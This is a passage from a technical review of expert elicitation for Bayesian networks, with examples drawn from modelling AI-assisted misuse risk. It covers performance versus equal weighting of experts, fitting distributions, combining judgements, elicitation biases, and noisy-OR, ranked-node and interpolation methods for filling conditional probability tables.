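The simple alternative is to weight every expert equally. Colson and Cooke compared this with performance weighting in their 33 studies, which date from 2006 to 2015. Performance weights scored better in 32 of them when they used the same calibration questions to set the weights and test the result, but this is an easy test. In a harder test, they set the weights with 80 per cent of a study's calibration questions, tested the combined judgement on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split.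 Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, a result with a probability of about 0.001 if the two approaches were equally good. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

The advantage of performance weights came from narrower distributions. On the held-out questions, the average accuracy score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, where a perfectly accurate forecaster would average 0.5. Answers with performance weights were therefore slightly less accurate but much more precise. That may be a poor tradeoff in a model of rare, severe harm, where a range that is too narrow can do more damage than one that is too wide.

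Clemen had earlier doubted that the advantage of performance weights would last beyond the calibration questions. In a test on 14 studies that removed one question at a time and predicted its answer from the others, performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng later used the same approach in two analyses and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but none when they expanded the set to 40.

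Colson and Cooke object that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and they give a coin example. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8, another gives it 0.2, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. Their records are equally good, so each gets half the weight and the combined forecast is 0.5. If the analyst removes one tail, the expert who favours heads appears to have the better record and gets four times the other's weight. The forecast for tails then drops to 0.32, even though the removed toss was a tail. Removing a head lowers the forecast for heads in the same way.

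The weights given to experts can change drastically with the choice of calibration questions. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one split of the questions, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on the split. The test results therefore support the method in general more than any particular set of weights. They also come from calibration questions, because the true values of the quantities of interest rarely become known. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both large comparisons, so an independent replication would be useful.

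The differences between experts seem to be real. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the experts in each panel a thousand times. If the differences were only luck, the original panel's average accuracy should have been in the top 5 per cent of the shuffled results in two or three of the 49 studies, but it was there in 20. They also estimate that in about a fifth of the panels the experts don't differ in any lasting way, and for those panels equal weights are no worse.

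Analysts who build Bayesian networks have weighted experts both equally and by performance. Blomaard, Nane and Hanea (2025), in *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization*, describe a network for bees and other pollinators in which ten experts had similar calibration scores, so the analysts weighted them equally. For a network on household food security, with five experts, the analysts used performance weights. Murray and colleagues weight all their experts equally, using calibration exercises for training but not to set the weights.

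### From answers to distributions

A Monte Carlo simulation needs a whole distribution for each input, and an expert has given only a range and a best guess. Murray and colleagues fit a beta distribution to each probability. This is a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β:

mean = α ÷ (α + β)

mode (the most probable value) = (α − 1) ÷ (α + β − 2), if α and β are both above 1

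For example, suppose an expert's best guess is 0.25, with a 90 per cent range from 0.10 to 0.55. A beta distribution with α = 3 and β = 7 fits these answers almost exactly. Its mode is 0.25 but its mean is 0.30, because the range extends further upwards than downwards.

Quantities such as the number of attackers have no natural upper limit, so Murray and colleagues use a PERT distribution, a version of the beta with a minimum a, a mode m and a maximum b:

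mean = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

A PERT distribution with a minimum of 10, a mode of 20 and a maximum of 90 has a mean of 30. The analyst adjusts the minimum and maximum until the curve matches the expert's stated confidence, so they are not the expert's own lowest and highest values. Murray and colleagues value these bounded curves because they exclude impossible values. But the curves also give zero probability to everything above the maximum, so the model leaves out any larger losses an attack could cause.

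Fitting a curve adds assumptions that the expert may not share. Hemming and colleagues point out that IDEA doesn't define "best guess", so one expert may give a mode and another a mean or median. They recommend telling the experts how the analyst will interpret their answers.

### Combining several experts

Averaging the limits of the experts' ranges is easy but can give absurd results. Cooke and colleagues imagine one expert whose 90 per cent range runs from 0 to 1 and another whose range runs from 10 to 11. The averaged limits are 5 and 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very improbable. Averaging the two *distributions* instead keeps half the probability near each expert's range and shows that they disagree.

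Averaging experts' medians causes a similar problem. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of their medians was 533, while the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200. Across 570 such predictions, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from averaging distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error when the weights were based on the experts' performance. Most of the improvement therefore came from averaging whole distributions rather than from weighting the experts. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge the evidence against averaging limits and best guesses, but recommend it for now because it is quick and easy to explain.

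In a network, the analyst also has to multiply the answers for different steps. Multiplying the most probable values generally doesn't give the most probable value of the product, and the same is true of medians. Multiplying the means does give the mean of the product, but only if the uncertainties about the steps are independent. For five independent steps that all have the beta distribution above, multiplying the modes gives 0.0010, while the mean probability that all five succeed is 0.0024.

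Experts' answers to different questions usually aren't independent, because an expert who expects attackers to do well at one step often expects them to do well at the others. Suppose one expert gives each of three steps a probability of 0.8 and another gives each 0.2. The median for every step is 0.5, and multiplying the medians gives 0.125. But the first expert's answers imply 0.512 and the second's imply 0.008, and the average of these is 0.26, more than twice the product of the medians.

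To avoid this, Murray and colleagues draw all the inputs for each run of the simulation from one randomly chosen expert. Each run then reflects one person's view of the whole attack, preserving the pattern across their answers, and the final distribution can have separate peaks where the experts disagree. The method doesn't fully represent the chance that an expert is too optimistic or too pessimistic about everything, because the draws from that expert's estimates for different steps apparently still vary independently.

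### How elicitation fails

People often stay too close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. To limit this anchoring, Hemming and colleagues prefer to hold back background data until after the first round. Murray and colleagues provide past success rates and incident reports from the start, which protects against the opposite mistake of ignoring the baseline. Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues give a classic example of this second mistake in *Issues in the Probability Elicitation Process of Expert-Based Bayesian Networks*. People told that Steve is shy, orderly and fond of detail guess that he is a librarian rather than a farmer, although there are many more farmers. An expert who has just seen an impressive AI demonstration could similarly forget how often attackers fail today. Anchoring may show up as answers that cluster around the supplied figure, while a neglected baseline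 may show up as estimates that imply far more successful attacks than the records contain.

Murray and colleagues tested whether a reviewer would accept wrong numbers. They falsified three of twelve baseline probabilities, rewrote the reasons to match, and warned the reviewer that some values might be false. The reviewer objected to all three. For instance, the team had raised one estimate from 50 to 85 per cent, and the reviewer suggested 60. The test used only one reviewer, who had been told to look for errors, so it doesn't show how far an unsuspecting panel would shift its estimates towards the figures it was given.

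Expert fatigue is a serious problem for large networks. Hemming and colleagues recommend at most 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. Murray and colleagues want estimates at about five levels of AI ability for each parameter, so a model with twenty parameters would need 100 estimates in each round, or five to seven full days at that rate. They spread the work out, but a single model can still take an expert up to a month of part-time effort. Partly for this reason, they have also tried using language models as estimators. Nunes and colleagues warn that bored or tired experts change their standards as they go along. An analyst can detect this by repeating an early question near the end.

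Attempts to save the experts' time can affect the model. The pollinator team reduced the number of states in its network so that the experts could finish. Murray and colleagues don't estimate uplift for steps with a baseline probability above 85 per cent. Raising one such step to 100 per cent could increase an attack's chance of success by at most 18 per cent in relative terms, but raising three could increase it by 63 per cent.

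A panel can also be unrepresentative. Hemming and colleagues suggest 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds, because seniority and reputation are poor guides to who will estimate well. Few people know both AI and the relevant kind of attack, and Murray and colleagues expect the shortage to be worse for biology than for cyber-attacks. Those who agree to take part may also have a professional stake in the answer, or be unusually worried about AI. Averaging reduces errors that differ from person to person, but not those that the whole panel shares. A large gap between the estimates of, say, security specialists and AI researchers suggests that the result depends on whom the organisers invited, though the gap may be missing only because they left one group out.

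Finally, experts may estimate a different probability from the one that belongs in the table. In the commuter network, they could confuse the probability that Norman is late given a strike with the probability of a strike given that Norman is late. Nunes and colleagues report that experts can find conditional probabilities hard to understand in mathematical notation, and that wording based on frequencies ("of 100 days with a strike, on how many is Norman late?") seems less prone to bias. Frequency wording works less well for events so rare that nobody can picture 100 of them.

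The conditions in the misuse studies are much more complicated. Murray and colleagues have experts imagine an AI model that solves one benchmark task more than nine times in ten, solves all easier tasks, and usually fails at harder ones. The expert must infer what else such a model could do, then estimate how a certain type of attacker would fare with it at one step, assuming the earlier steps succeeded. An expert who instead pictures a familiar product, or includes the risk of failing at an earlier step, will still give a plausible number, so the mistake is more likely to appear in the written reasons or the discussion than in the estimate.

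### Finding calibration questions for misuse

Calibration questions are most useful when they closely resemble the questions of interest. In a study that Soares and colleagues describe, experts forecast how often bacteria would resist certain antibiotics, and the ten calibration questions covered the same resistance rates in past years. Hardly any such questions exist for AI misuse. The experts estimate what attackers would achieve with an AI model of a specified ability, and past attacks don't reveal this, because investigators seldom know which AI systems the attackers used or how much those systems helped. Murray and colleagues add that AI abilities and attack figures are changing at the same time, so it is difficult to attribute a change in one to the other.

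Cooke and colleagues are more optimistic about finding calibration questions in general. They advise analysts to describe the experiment that would settle the question if it were practical, and then to look for similar experiments with unpublished results. For cyber-attacks, an analyst could use recent incident statistics or benchmark scores that the experts haven't seen. But an expert who knows how often ransomware attacks succeed may still misjudge what AI will change, and predicting benchmark scores well may require little knowledge of criminals. The evidence for performance weights comes from panels that researchers scored and tested on the same set of questions, so it provides little support for weights based on questions so different from those the experts answer for the model.

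The closest substitute may be an uplift study, an experiment that compares how well people perform a task with and without AI. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before the results of such studies in cybersecurity are known, and they expect this comparison to be the least noisy check available. But the studies would measure performance on test tasks rather than the success rates of real attackers against real defences, which the network requires.

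## Filling a table with one number per cause

A panel can answer at most about 20 questions in a day, and a single table in a Bayesian network can need hundreds of numbers. The number of rows in a conditional probability table is the product of the parents' numbers of states. Each row needs one number fewer than the child has states, because the probabilities in a row add up to 1:

numbers to elicit = (states of parent 1 × states of parent 2 × …) × (states of the child − 1)

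A three-state child with five three-state parents needs a table with 3⁵ = 243 rows and 486 numbers, two for each row. At 20 numbers a day, filling that table would take nearly five working weeks. According to Drużdżel's teaching slides, *Building Bayesian Networks*, practical models often have nodes with 10 to 15 parents. Each of those nodes would need between 1,024 and 32,768 numbers even if every node had only two states.

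Experts sometimes have to give even more numbers than the formula requires. The main table in the household food security network has 12 rows and four child states, so 36 numbers would have been enough. But the experts gave medians, which don't have to add up to 1, so the team asked for all 48 and rescaled them afterwards (Barons, Mascaro and Hanea, 2021, *Balancing the Elicitation Burden and the Richness of Expert Input*).

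### Making the table smaller

An analyst can first try to redraw the network. For the table with 486 numbers, the savings would be:

| Change | Rows | Numbers to elicit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 243 | 486 |
| Remove one parent | 81 | 162 |
| Group three parents under a new three-state node | 27 + 27 | 108 |
| Give every node two states | 32 | 32 |

Each change loses some information. After the analyst removes a parent, every remaining entry is an average over that parent's states, and it is right only for the mix of cases the expert had in mind. If the removed parent is the attacker's skill, and skilled attackers later become more common, the whole table will be out of date. If it is a shared cause, like the train strike, the network also loses the link between that parent's children.

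Merging states hides the differences between them. In the cyber study, for example, each tactic has only two states, so partial success can't be recorded. Henrion (1987), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, describes a sensible way to choose which variables to simplify. The network had about 30 nodes and helped to diagnose root disorders in apple trees, mainly to decide whether to treat a tree with fungicide. Henrion kept three or four states for the variables most likely to affect that decision and gave most of the others two.

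The third change, adding an intermediate node, is called "parent divorcing". The child then depends on the grouped parents only through the new node, which summarises them. Any two combinations of parent values that give the same summary must therefore have the same effect on the child. In the apple network, a plant pathologist judged that stress from waterlogging and stress from a cold winter had the same effects on three symptoms and on the tree's susceptibility to a fungus. Henrion added a node called "abiotic stress", whose level is the higher of the two. This cut four tables to a third of their size, and the new node needed no estimates because a fixed rule sets its level. If only waterlogging had made the tree more susceptible to the fungus, the network could not have represented that difference.

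### The noisy-OR rule

The analyst can also keep all the parents and assume a rule for calculating most of the table from a few numbers. The most popular rule is the noisy-OR, which Li, Poupart and van Beek (2011) trace to work by Good in 1961 and Pearl in 1988.

Suppose a patient may have two infections. Infection A causes a fever with probability 0.8, and infection B does with probability 0.5. A patient with both has no fever only if A fails to cause one (probability 0.2) and B also fails (probability 0.5). If the two failures are independent, the probability of no fever is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the probability of a fever is 0.9. The calculation is the same as for attack steps joined by OR, except that the product includes only the causes that are present, and each p is the probability that one cause produces the effect by itself. The rule is "noisy" because a cause can be present without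 producing the effect.

In this form, a patient with neither infection can't have a fever, which is unrealistic. The leaky noisy-OR adds a background probability, the leak, for all the causes the network leaves out. *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* (Pradhan, Provan and colleagues, 1994) treats the leak as one more cause that is always present. With a leak of 0.1, the probability of a fever in a patient with both infections is 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.91.

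For five two-state causes, an expert then gives six numbers, one for each cause and one for the leak, instead of the 32 in the full table. The questions are also simpler. Díez (1993), in *Parameter adjustment in Bayes networks. The generalized noisy OR-gate*, argues that an expert can much more easily say how probable a disease is when a single cause is present than answer many questions about combinations of causes.

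These savings depend on three assumptions, which Drużdżel's slides list as conditions for using the rule. Each cause must be able to produce the effect without the others. The mechanisms must be independent, so that whether infection A causes a fever doesn't depend on whether B is present or has caused one. Any causes outside the network must also act independently of those inside it. The causes themselves may depend on each other. If infections A and B often occur in the same people, the analyst can represent this with an arrow between them or a shared parent.

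Most software expands the six numbers into all 32 before calculating. Renooij and van der Gaag (2019) point out in *The Hidden Elegance of Causal Interaction Models* that the expanded table no longer shows that the analyst assumed a rule. A reader could easily think that experts had estimated every entry, which weakens the claim that Bayesian networks make assumptions visible. Renooij and van der Gaag propose replacing the table with a chain of small tables that add one cause at a time. For ten causes without a leak, the chain holds 38 probabilities instead of 1,024, and 28 of the 38 are 0 or 1. This form of parent divorcing loses nothing, because the order of the causes makes no difference under the noisy-OR assumptions.

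### Two questions that sound alike

Experts can give the number for a cause in two ways, and each needs its own formula. As Drużdżel's slides explain, Henrion's question is how probable the effect is when one cause is present and all the other causes *in the network* are absent. The answer includes the leak, since background causes may still be at work. Díez's question supposes that the background causes are absent too. If p₀ is the leak, the formulas are:

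Díez: P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₖ)

Henrion: P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × [(1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)] × … × [(1 − pₖ) ÷ (1 − p₀)]

The divisions in the second formula remove the leak from each expert's answer, so that it counts only once. With the same three numbers as before, the two formulas fill the table differently:

| Infections present | Díez | Henrion |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
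| A only | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| B only | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The two formulas give the same result if each is used with answers to its own question. If an expert answers Henrion's question but the analyst uses Díez's formula, the leak is counted again for every cause. The error is small in this table but can be large. With five causes at 0.3 each and a leak of 0.2, Henrion's formula gives 0.59 when all five are present, and Díez's gives 0.87.

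Henrion's question seems safer where records exist, because a doctor who has seen many patients with infection A has seen them with all the usual background causes present. Kaemingk (2021) makes a related point in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian networks of the noisy-OR model and its generalisations*, which is that nobody can separate the effect of a single cause from an effect that would have occurred anyway. Díez's question requires the expert to separate them mentally.

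### Requirements and degrees

The noisy-AND is for effects that need several conditions. Drużdżel's slides derive it by swapping "present" and "absent" for every node in the noisy-OR, so each number becomes the probability that a *missing* condition is enough to prevent the effect. Suppose a concert requires a ticket and proof of age, and staff turn away 95 per cent of people without a ticket and 40 per cent of those without proof of age. If the two checks are independent, someone with neither gets in with probability 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, whereas a plain AND would give 0.

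Díez studied the OR form because it appears much more often than the AND form. That may be true in medical diagnosis, where one symptom can have a dozen possible causes. Misuse pathways consist largely of steps that must all succeed, so the AND form matters more for them.

The noisy-MAX extends the noisy-OR to nodes with several ordered states, such as no, mild and severe fatigue. Each cause independently produces some level of the effect, and the child takes the highest. For any level x, the rule is:

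P(effect at most x) = the product, over the causes, of P(effect at most x | only that cause is present)

Suppose flu alone leads to no, mild or severe fatigue with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and anaemia alone does so with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. For a patient with both, the probability of no fatigue is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The probability of at most mild fatigue is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which leaves 0.48 for mild and 0.44 for severe. The rule doesn't let effects accumulate, so if flu and anaemia each produce mild fatigue, the result is still mild, although two mild effects might well add up to a severe one.

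A noisy-MAX can fill the table of 486 numbers from 20 probabilities, or 22 with a leak. Each of the five parents has two states other than "absent", and each of those states needs two probabilities.

### How well the rules fit

Henrion tested the rules on tables that the plant pathologist had already filled in. One table gave the probability that an apple tree would keep growing late in the season. It had three causes and so eight entries. A leaky noisy-OR needed only four numbers and produced almost the same table. For a warm autumn combined with late pruning, for example, the expert's estimate was 0.9 and the rule gave 0.91. For another table, a version of the rule for causes with several levels reduced 18 numbers to 5. The largest difference from the expert's entries was 0.15. The results are encouraging, but they come from one expert and one subject.

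In a broader test, Zagorecki and Druzdzel (2013), in *Knowledge Engineering for Bayesian Networks*, wrote an algorithm that finds the noisy-MAX closest to an existing table and applied it to three networks. Vomlel, Kratochvíl and Kratochvíl (2023) note that the builders of these networks hadn't used noisy-MAX, so a good fit wasn't guaranteed. Blomaard and colleagues report that it fitted up to half of the tables well in two of the three networks.

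That rate is high for such a simple rule, but at least half of the tables still didn't fit well. An analyst with an empty table can't run the algorithm to find out whether the rule fits it. The algorithm also used the complete table to choose the best numbers, whereas an expert has to supply them without it.

A rule that distorts some entries may hardly affect the network's output, which is what matters in the end. Bolt and van der Gaag (2010), in *An Empirical Study of the Use of the Noisy-Or Model*, tested this on a network for the early detection of classical swine fever. The network uses the signs a vet observes to estimate the probability that a pig farm has the disease. Bolt and van der Gaag made a second version with the noisy-OR and compared the two on real data. According to Blomaard and colleagues, the second version needed 348 numbers instead of 470, and it performed no worse.

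The saving was only about a quarter, so most of the network stayed the same. The original was an imperfect standard, because a single expert had estimated all its probabilities (van der Gaag et al., 2012). Diagnosis also tolerates more error than risk estimation. A vet mainly needs to know whether a farm is suspicious enough to investigate, and a moderate error in the probability often won't change that. In a model of expected harm, the probability is used directly to calculate the result, so the same error would change the estimate.

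Pradhan and colleagues used the noisy-MAX at a much larger scale, in a medical network with 448 nodes and 908 arrows. They converted an older knowledge base's ratings of how often findings occur into probabilities, and had to assess only about 560 more. This shows that such a network is feasible to build, but not that its probabilities are accurate.

### When the rule does harm

In *Using the noisy-OR model can be harmful ... but it often is not* (2011), Woudenberg and van der Gaag investigated why tests kept finding so little damage from the noisy-OR rule. They concluded that careless use can substantially worsen a network's performance, but that the rule works more widely than its assumptions suggest. Their later study, *Propagation effects of model-calculated probability values in Bayesian networks* (2015), found that careless use can produce poorly calibrated outputs and identified the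 conditions under which this happens.

With two causes, the expert supplies every entry in the table except the one for both causes together, which the noisy-OR calculates. An error in that entry affects the overall probability of the effect in proportion to how often both causes are present. Suppose the entry is wrong by 0.3 and the causes are independent. If each cause is present a tenth of the time, the overall probability is wrong by 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003. If each is present nine-tenths of the time, it is wrong by 0.3 × 0.81 ≈ 0.24. According to Kaemingk's summary of the findings, errors of this kind are large only when both causes are likely. Errors can also be large when the network is used to infer causes from the effect, if some causes are very likely or very unlikely.

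Most diseases in a diagnostic network are rare and few patients have two at once, so errors in the calculated entries for combined causes have little effect. This helps explain the good test results. In a misuse model, however, the analyst often wants to know what happens when a capable AI system and a determined attacker are both present. If both are parents in a noisy-OR, the answer is the calculated entry for that combination, including all of its error.

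How large the error is depends on how the causes interact. In these three cases the probabilities are invented, and the rule has no leak:

| Causes and effect | First alone | Second alone | Both, by noisy-OR | Both, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One drug raises blood pressure, another lowers it; the patient's pressure is abnormal | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.3 |
| Two people try to lift a piano; it leaves the ground | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
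| Two students have read the same book; at least one can answer a question | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.7 |

Under a noisy-OR, adding a cause can never make the effect less likely, so when drugs cancel each other out, no choice of numbers for the individual drugs can reproduce the true table. *An intercausal cancellation model for Bayesian-network engineering* (Woudenberg, van der Gaag and Rademaker, 2015) presents another rule for such cases, with an example from pharmacology. The rule needs about as little information as the noisy-OR.

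The piano movers reinforce each other, so the rule underestimates their chance of succeeding together by a factor of nine. Each student is a good source of answers, but they know the same ones, so the second adds nothing to the first and the rule overestimates what they can do together.

AI assistance may supply exactly the knowledge that a skilled attacker lacks, so that the two achieve far more together than separately. Or it may repeat what the attacker could have found elsewhere. A noisy-OR would underestimate the risk in the first case and overestimate it in the second, so an analyst can't defend the rule as a cautious simplification. With little extra effort, the analyst can ask the experts for a few of the entries for combined causes directly and compare them with what the rule gives.

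Some variables don't suit the rule. Díez stresses that each parent should be something, such as a disease, that is present or absent and can produce the effect. A patient's age doesn't qualify, because it is never absent and only changes how likely other causes are to have their effect. An attacker's skill is similar. *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks*, which describes software for defence-related networks, reports that parents in such networks seldom act independently and that nodes often have more than two states. For variables like these, analysts often ask experts to estimate a few rows of the table, then interpolate the rest.

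## Filling a table by interpolation

Food security is best in a household with a high income, good access to shops and plenty of food on sale, and worst in a household with none of these. Every other combination falls in between. If the states of a child node and all its parents have an order like this, an expert can describe a few rows of the conditional probability table, or say how much each parent matters, and a rule can calculate the rest. The rule assumes that a better state of a parent makes better states of the child more likely.

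*Advancing construction of conditional probability tables of Bayesian networks* (Laitila and Virtanen, 2022) compares how many numbers such methods need. For a child node with five states and three parents, each also with five states, the full table needs 500 numbers and a noisy-MAX needs 48. The ranked nodes method needs 4 in its simplest form, InterBeta needs 11, and functional interpolation needs 32.

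### Ranked nodes

Fenton, Neil and Caballero designed the method in *Using Ranked Nodes to Model Qualitative Judgments in Bayesian Networks* for variables that people can rate from very low to very high but can't measure, such as the quality of a company's testing staff. The method places each variable on a hidden scale from 0 to 1 and divides the scale equally among the variable's states. With five states, "very low" covers 0 to 0.2, "low" covers 0.2 to 0.4, and so on.

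For each combination of the parents' states, the child has a truncated normal distribution on this scale. This is a bell curve cut off at 0 and 1, then rescaled so that the total probability is still 1. The curve's centre is a weighted average of the parents' positions X₁, …, Xₙ, and a variance that the expert chooses sets how far it spreads:

centre = (w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

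The probability of each state is the area under the curve within that state's interval. In a network for a telecoms company, the effectiveness of testing depended on the quality of the staff, with a weight of 3, and the quality of the process, with a weight of 1. The variance was 0.01. If the staff are very good (midpoint 0.9) and the process is very poor (midpoint 0.1), the curve's centre is (3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) ÷ 4 = 0.7. Effectiveness is then high with probability 0.68, and medium or very high with probability 0.16 each. The full method averages over several points in each parent's interval, so its probabilities are slightly more spread out.

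A weighted average lets a strong parent make up for a weak one. That is wrong when both are requirements, so the method also offers a weighted minimum:

centre = the smallest value, over the parents, of (wᵢXᵢ + the sum of the other parents' positions) ÷ (wᵢ + n − 1)

The weighted minimum equals the plain average when every weight is 1. As the weights grow, it approaches the lowest parent position, much like a graded AND. A weighted maximum approaches the highest parent position instead, and a fourth function mixes the lowest and highest positions.

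These weights are hard to interpret, even in the inventors' own example. An expert told Fenton and colleagues that testing by very poor staff would be close to very ineffective, however much effort they made, and that very good staff who made very little effort would get poor results. The paper uses weights of 3 for staff and 1 for effort. With midpoints of 0.1 for the lowest state and 0.9 for the highest, those weights centre the results for very poor staff making the most effort at 0.3 ("low"), and for very good staff making the least effort at 0.5 ("medium"). Both are roughly one state better than the expert described. Weights of 7 and 3 would give 0.2 and 0.3.

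Experts often choose the settings by trial and error, which Laitila and Virtanen consider a serious obstacle. In their alternative, the expert names the child's two most probable states in scenarios where one parent is in its worst state and the others are in their best, or the reverse. A program then finds which functions and weights fit these answers. With three parents of five states each, the expert answers six of these questions and five preliminary ones, so the figure of four numbers understates the work.

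The method can still save a lot of time. In one safety network, six experts spent 12 hours on the largest table and filled in only 81 of its 324 entries by hand. With ranked nodes, the whole table took seven settings and an hour of each expert's time. Fenton and colleagues estimate savings of 84 per cent for that entire network and at least 93 per cent for another. They also found inconsistencies in a table filled in by hand. In the telecoms network, improving the testing process from very low to low raised the most probable effectiveness from medium to high, but improving it further brought effectiveness back to medium. Fenton and colleagues concede that the case study isn't a rigorous comparison with other methods, and Fenton and Neil were affiliated with the company behind the method's commercial software.

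### Functional interpolation

In functional interpolation, the expert fills in every row where each parent is in its best or worst state. *Bayesian Belief Networks and Human Error Quantification* (Podofillini, Mkrtchyan and Dang, 2015) demonstrates the method on human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people such as nuclear plant operators make dangerous errors. In the paper's example, the probability of an error has five states, which can be numbered from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). It depends on the task's complexity and the interface between the operator and the machine.

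The expert supplies four of the table's twelve rows. A program fits a normal distribution to each of them, then interpolates the means and standard deviations in straight lines. These are the means, with the expert's rows in bold:

| Task complexity | Very helpful interface | Nominal interface | Inadequate interface | Error-forcing interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | **1.2** | 2.4 | 3.6 | **4.8** |
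| Nominal | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Very high | **3.5** | 3.9 | 4.3 | **4.7** |

For a nominal interface and nominal complexity, the mean is 3.2 and the standard deviation is 0.52. The program converts these back into probabilities for the five states.

In the expert's rows, the parents interact. Complexity makes errors much more likely when the interface is very helpful, but makes hardly any difference when the interface is error-forcing, because errors are very likely anyway. A single weighted average would give complexity the same effect in both cases. The standard deviations can also differ between rows, whereas a ranked node normally has one variance for the whole table.

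The expert must supply 2ⁿ rows for n parents, which is 8 rows for three parents and 1,024 for ten. Podofillini and colleagues also admit that "anything goes within the anchors", meaning that nothing checks the rows between those the expert supplied. For example, an inadequate interface might be nearly as bad as an error-forcing one, but linear interpolation would still give it a mean of 3.6 for a very simple task.

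### InterBeta

InterBeta, which Mascaro and Woodberry devised, can work from only two rows. The expert gives the child's probabilities when all the parents are at their worst and when all are at their best. A program fits a beta distribution to each row, and every other row receives a weight W between 0 (the worst row) and 1 (the best). The program then interpolates the two parameters of the beta distribution:

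α = W × α(best) + (1 − W) × α(worst)

β = W × β(best) + (1 − W) × β(worst)

Suppose the worst row is Beta(2, 6), with a mean of 0.25, and the best row is Beta(6, 2), with a mean of 0.75. For a row with a weight of 0.25:

α = 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3

β = 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 6 = 5

The row's distribution is Beta(3, 5), with a mean of 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375. The program divides the scale from 0 to 1 into equal parts, one for each of the child's states, and enters the distribution's probability for each part in the table. For a child with three states, the probabilities of low, medium and high are 0.429, 0.525 and 0.045.

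Barons and colleagues reject directly averaging the probabilities in the worst and best rows because it distorts the shape of the middle rows. The medium state has a probability of 0.257 in both the worst and best rows, so averaging would give it the same probability in every row between them. The average for this row would be 0.554, 0.257 and 0.189, which makes the high state more than four times as probable as interpolating the parameters does.

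When the expert is much more certain about one end than the other, interpolating α and β pulls the middle rows towards the more certain end, because its narrower distribution has larger parameters. If the worst row were Beta(20, 60), its mean would still be 0.25, but a row halfway between worst and best would be Beta(13, 31), with a mean of 0.30 instead of 0.50. Interpolating the mean and variance would avoid this, but Barons and colleagues tried both methods and found neither clearly better.

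The simplest way to set the row weights is to space each parent's states evenly from 0 to 1 and count every parent equally. A household with poor access to shops (0), good availability of food (1) and a moderate income (0.5) then has a row weight of 0.5. In other versions, the expert also gives a weight for each parent, for each state of each parent, or for each row.

The usual formula for the row weight is an arithmetic mean. With a geometric mean, any parent in its worst state makes the row weight zero, so the row is identical to the worst row. Blomaard and colleagues see this as a drawback, and for most variables it is. A geometric mean would be right for a set of strict requirements, since one missing requirement is enough for failure.

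They also propose ExtraBeta, in which experts choose a "good" row and a "bad" row that they know something about, instead of the best and worst rows. The program extrapolates to the rows beyond them. This could help when nobody has seen the best or worst case, but extrapolation can produce invalid parameters. If Beta(2, 6) and Beta(6, 2) belonged to rows with weights of 0.25 and 0.75, continuing the line to the worst row would give α = 0, but a beta distribution requires α to be positive.

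### Three older methods

Cain's calculator interpolates directly between probabilities. The expert fills in the best row, the worst row and one more row for each change in a parent's state. The calculator has no procedure for children with more than three states. In the EBBN method (Elicitation for Bayesian Belief Networks), the expert fills in as many rows as the child has states and gives a weight for each parent, and the program interpolates between those rows. Røed's method is closer to ranked nodes, because it calculates the table from the parents' weights and a number for how spread out the child's distribution is, but its only function is similar to the weighted average. For the table with 500 numbers, Laitila and Virtanen count 48 numbers that the expert has to give with Cain's calculator, 26 with EBBN and 12 with Røed's method.

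### How well the methods reproduce experts' tables

Mkrtchyan, Podofillini and Dang (2016), in *Methods for building Conditional Probability Tables of Bayesian Belief Networks*, compared functional interpolation, ranked nodes and the three older methods on two simple examples from human reliability analysis, to see whether each could represent strong factors, interactions and different degrees of uncertainty. The 2015 slides show the two patterns they examined. In one, an error-forcing interface makes an error likely whatever the other conditions. In the other, high complexity and high time pressure together always do. All the methods had some difficulty with interactions or varying uncertainty. Functional interpolation had the least, but the number of rows it needs grows exponentially. The researchers also developed functional interpolation and chose tests on which it could be expected to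 do well, so the result is weak evidence of how the methods would rank on ordinary tables.

Blomaard and colleagues ran a broader test on 34 tables that experts had already filled in completely. Eleven were versions of one table for honey bees, from ten individual experts and their equally weighted average. Seven were versions of the food security table, from five experts and two ways of combining their answers. The other 16 came from a network about polar bear survival, and a team of eight experts had filled them in by passing round a spreadsheet. For each method, a program searched for the settings that reproduced the full table most closely.

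The main measure of error was the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the experts give the child's states the probabilities P₁, P₂, … in some row and the method gives Q₁, Q₂, …, the error for the row is:

P₁ × ln(P₁ ÷ Q₁) + P₂ × ln(P₂ ÷ Q₂) + …

The error for a table is the average of its rows' errors. An error of 0 means perfect agreement. If the experts give 50:50 for a row and the method produces 80:20, the row's error is 0.22.

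The largest table, about sea ice, had three parents, 72 rows and 288 entries. The results below include the errors for this table, the average over all 16 polar bear tables, and the errors for the experts' equally weighted answers on food security and honey bees:

| Method | Numbers needed, ice | Error, ice | Error, polar bears (average) | Error, food security | Error, honey bees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
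| Ranked nodes | 16 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.003 |
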